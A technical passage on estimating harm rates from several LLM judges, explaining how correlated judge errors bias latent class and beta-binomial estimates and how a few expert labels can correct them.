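The least plausible assumption for AI judges is that their errors are independent. Suppose all three judges flag the same 400 outputs and pass the other 9,600. The latent class model then fits perfectly with a sensitivity and specificity of 1 for every judge, and it returns the raw rate of 4% even if the judges share the same errors.

A small overlap in the judges' errors is enough to distort the estimated rates. The middle row below assumes that all three judges wrongly flag the same 1% of harmless outputs (about 99). Their errors are otherwise independent, and each judge still has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 overall.

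| Judges' errors | Estimated harm rate | Estimated Se | Estimated Sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.3% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Three judges share some false alarms | 2.2% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Judges always agree | 4.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, the model treats most of the 99 misleading outputs as harmful, because independent judges would almost never all flag a harmless output. The model fits perfectly in every row because its seven unknowns can match the seven counts exactly, so no count remains to test the assumption that the judges are independent.

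*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* proves more generally that if the judges' errors may depend on each other in any way, any set of verdicts is compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%. Harmful and harmless outputs could both produce exactly the mix of verdict patterns that the developer observes, and the mix would then be the same whatever the share of harmful outputs. Assuming that harmful outputs get at least as many flags as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two mixes could still be equal.

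Data in the same paper show how badly the independence assumption can fail. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 each labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and experts found that 65% were toxic. The paper reports the share of responses that received each combination of verdicts. Putting those shares into the three-judge formula gives an estimate of 51% toxic, which is further from the experts' 65% than the 56% that GPT-4 flagged.

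| Judge | Sensitivity by expert labels | Sensitivity by the latent class model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Claude 2 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

All three judges missed the same 14.2% of toxic responses, whereas independent judges with these sensitivities would all have missed 4.5%. The model assigns most of these shared misses to the non-toxic class, so it underestimates the toxicity rate and overestimates the judges' accuracy.

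### How strongly AI judges' errors are correlated

These three judges are old, but shared errors are not limited to old models. Kim and colleagues, cited earlier for finding that models often choose the same wrong answer, also looked at what predicts this. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

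Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The reference was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Nine judges come to about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Dawid–Skene labelled slightly fewer items correctly than a majority vote on this data set (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more on another. The task is a hard one, and each judge was wrong on roughly a third of the items, but the correlation was similar (0.44) on a benchmark where the panel was right 93% of the time.

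More recent models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, the correlation was 0.60.

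For comparison, the false alarms in the middle row of the table above have a correlation of only 0.33, which was enough to raise the estimate from 1.3% to 2.2%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the latent class model requires the judges' errors to be independent among harmful outputs and among harmless outputs separately, while these studies pool all errors.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't make them independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open-weight judge was only 0.07, so mixing strong and weak judges comes closer to independence. A developer could also pair a language model with a specialised decision model, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated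 nearly all of the decision model's confident errors.

Judges' errors can also be dependent when the judges share no training. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each judge catches 95% of blatant harm and half of subtle harm. If one judge misses a harmful output, the harm is probably subtle, so the others are more likely to miss it too. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes the medical equivalent, where every test's sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is.

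### Adding dependence to the model

Medical statisticians have known about this problem for decades. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that if tests are positively correlated in general, latent class analysis overstates both their sensitivity and their specificity. The study found no such correlation among its laboratory methods.

One remedy is to add a term for each dependent pair of judges. The probability that judges 1 and 2 both flag a harmful output becomes Se₁ · Se₂ plus a covariance, and harmless outputs get a similar term. With three judges and one set of outputs, allowing one pair to be dependent in both classes raises the number of unknowns from seven to nine, but there are still only seven counts to estimate them from. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021)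 describes this shortage and presents an algorithm to work around it.

Another remedy gives each output a hidden difficulty that affects all the judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) uses Ising models to represent dependence between AI judges directly.

Adding judges provides extra counts for checking a model, but these may not show which form of dependence between judges is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, summarises simulations by Albert and Dodd and others. Models that assumed different forms of dependence between tests gave substantially different estimates of prevalence and accuracy, but with ten or fewer tests it was typically very difficult to tell from the data which form was right. A developer's model could therefore fit the judges' verdicts well and still give the wrong harm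 rate.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which ones are dependent. This is sensible for two blood tests that measure the same antibody. For AI judges, the developer has little basis for this decision, because each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined judges from different model families.

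Ignoring dependence between judges may still give a better estimate than ignoring their errors. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating an imperfect test as the gold standard. In the running example, 2.2% is closer to the truth than 4%. In the toxicity data, though, the latent class estimate was worse than GPT-4's raw rate.

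### Asking one judge ten times

A developer with only one judge might run it several times on each output and treat the runs as separate tests, but the runs would probably not be independent given the truth, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes, as noted earlier. If they were independent, three runs would be enough to estimate θ, Se and Sp, since all runs have the same accuracy.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measures how much repeated runs add. It uses 150 items from VerifyBench and 100 from its harder version, VerifyBench-Hard. For each item, the judge decides whether a response agrees with a reference answer, and people have labelled the correct verdict. Seven open-weight models judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments.

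Before collecting the data, Zhang and Martinez predicted each judge's total error (the miss rate plus the false-alarm rate, or 1 − J) from accuracy figures that VerifyBench's creators had published for five of the models. Half of the benchmark's responses are correct, so the total error is twice the share of wrong verdicts.

| Judge | Predicted total error | Measured total error | Independent runs that ten runs are worth |
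|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.947 | 0.908 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.378 | 0.439 | 1.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.120 | 0.177 | 1.35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.104 | 0.110 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.084 | 0.132 | 1.34 |

The judges were about as accurate as predicted, with every prediction within about 0.06 of the measurement. The last column uses the formula for independent votes, with runs in place of judges. More runs would barely help, because its value can't exceed 1/ρ, which is below 2 for every judge in the table.

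The binomial model, a latent class model that assumes independent runs, underestimated the total error in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and data set, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the miss rate (Zhang and Martinez's false acceptance rate, since they treat "correct" as the positive class) did not contain the measured value in any of them. As with judges that always agree, the cause is the agreement between verdicts. Most items got nearly ten identical verdicts, which would imply a judge that hardly ever errs if the runs were independent.

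Their alternative gives each output its own probability of getting a flag, drawn from a beta distribution whose average is Se for harmful outputs and 1 − Sp for harmless ones. The number of flags in N runs then follows

θ · BetaBin(N, Se · s, (1 − Se) · s) + (1 − θ) · BetaBin(N, (1 − Sp) · s, Sp · s)

with s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs. Estimating ρ as well takes at least five runs per output. On VerifyBench, this beta-binomial model's intervals contained the true prevalence and the miss rate about 90% of the time, but the intervals for the miss rate were 53 points wide on average. In simulations with a total error of 0.25, the model still underestimated it by about 0.10 when ρ was 0.75 and by 0.19 when ρ was 0.90. Many of the measured correlations were in that range.

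The error also depends on how accurate the judges are. The estimated prevalence was off by 2.7 points on average for judges with a J above 0.8, and by 33.5 points for judges with a J below 0.2. An error of 2.7 points would be tolerable in the two samples, where the prevalence was 49% and 24%, but it is twice the true rate in the running example.

### What a few reference labels can fix

Zhang and Martinez then gave the beta-binomial model the true labels for 10% of the items. The average error in prevalence fell from 12.2 points to 2.7 where J was positive, and from 27.3 to 4.0 where J was zero or negative. Labels also remove the need to assume that the judge does better than chance.

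These gains are partly an artefact, because the researchers chose the labelled items so that their share of correct responses matched the whole sample's. As they acknowledge, this nearly reveals the rate being estimated. For weak judges, five to seven labels appeared to cut the error from 28.6 points to 3.0, whereas the share of correct responses among seven randomly chosen items has a standard error of up to 19 points. In a simulation with randomly chosen labelled items, both their model and prediction-powered inference were nearly unbiased, and their model was somewhat more precise. They nevertheless recommend prediction-powered inference to anyone who needs only a rate and has a random labelled sample, because it makes fewer assumptions.

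With several judges, the most informative outputs to label are those on which all the judges agree. In the middle row of the table of shared errors, all three judges flag 165 outputs. Only 40% of these are harmful, but the latent class model implies that practically all of them are. If experts labelled 20, they would find about 8 harmful ones, which is enough to reject the model. In the toxicity data, about a quarter of the responses that all three judges passed were toxic, but the model implies that almost none were. Labelling 40 of these responses would reveal about 10 or 11 toxic ones.

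The developer can then drop the assumption that the judges' errors are independent and apply the predictive-value correction to patterns of votes instead of single verdicts. If experts label a random sample of the outputs with each pattern, the result is valid regardless of how the judges' errors depend on each other.

As with a single judge, a few labels can't correct for misses when harm is rare. In the same example, all three judges pass 9,192 outputs. If experts labelled 200 of these and found no harm, that result would still be consistent with up to about 138 harmful outputs in the group, more than the 130 actually in the whole batch.
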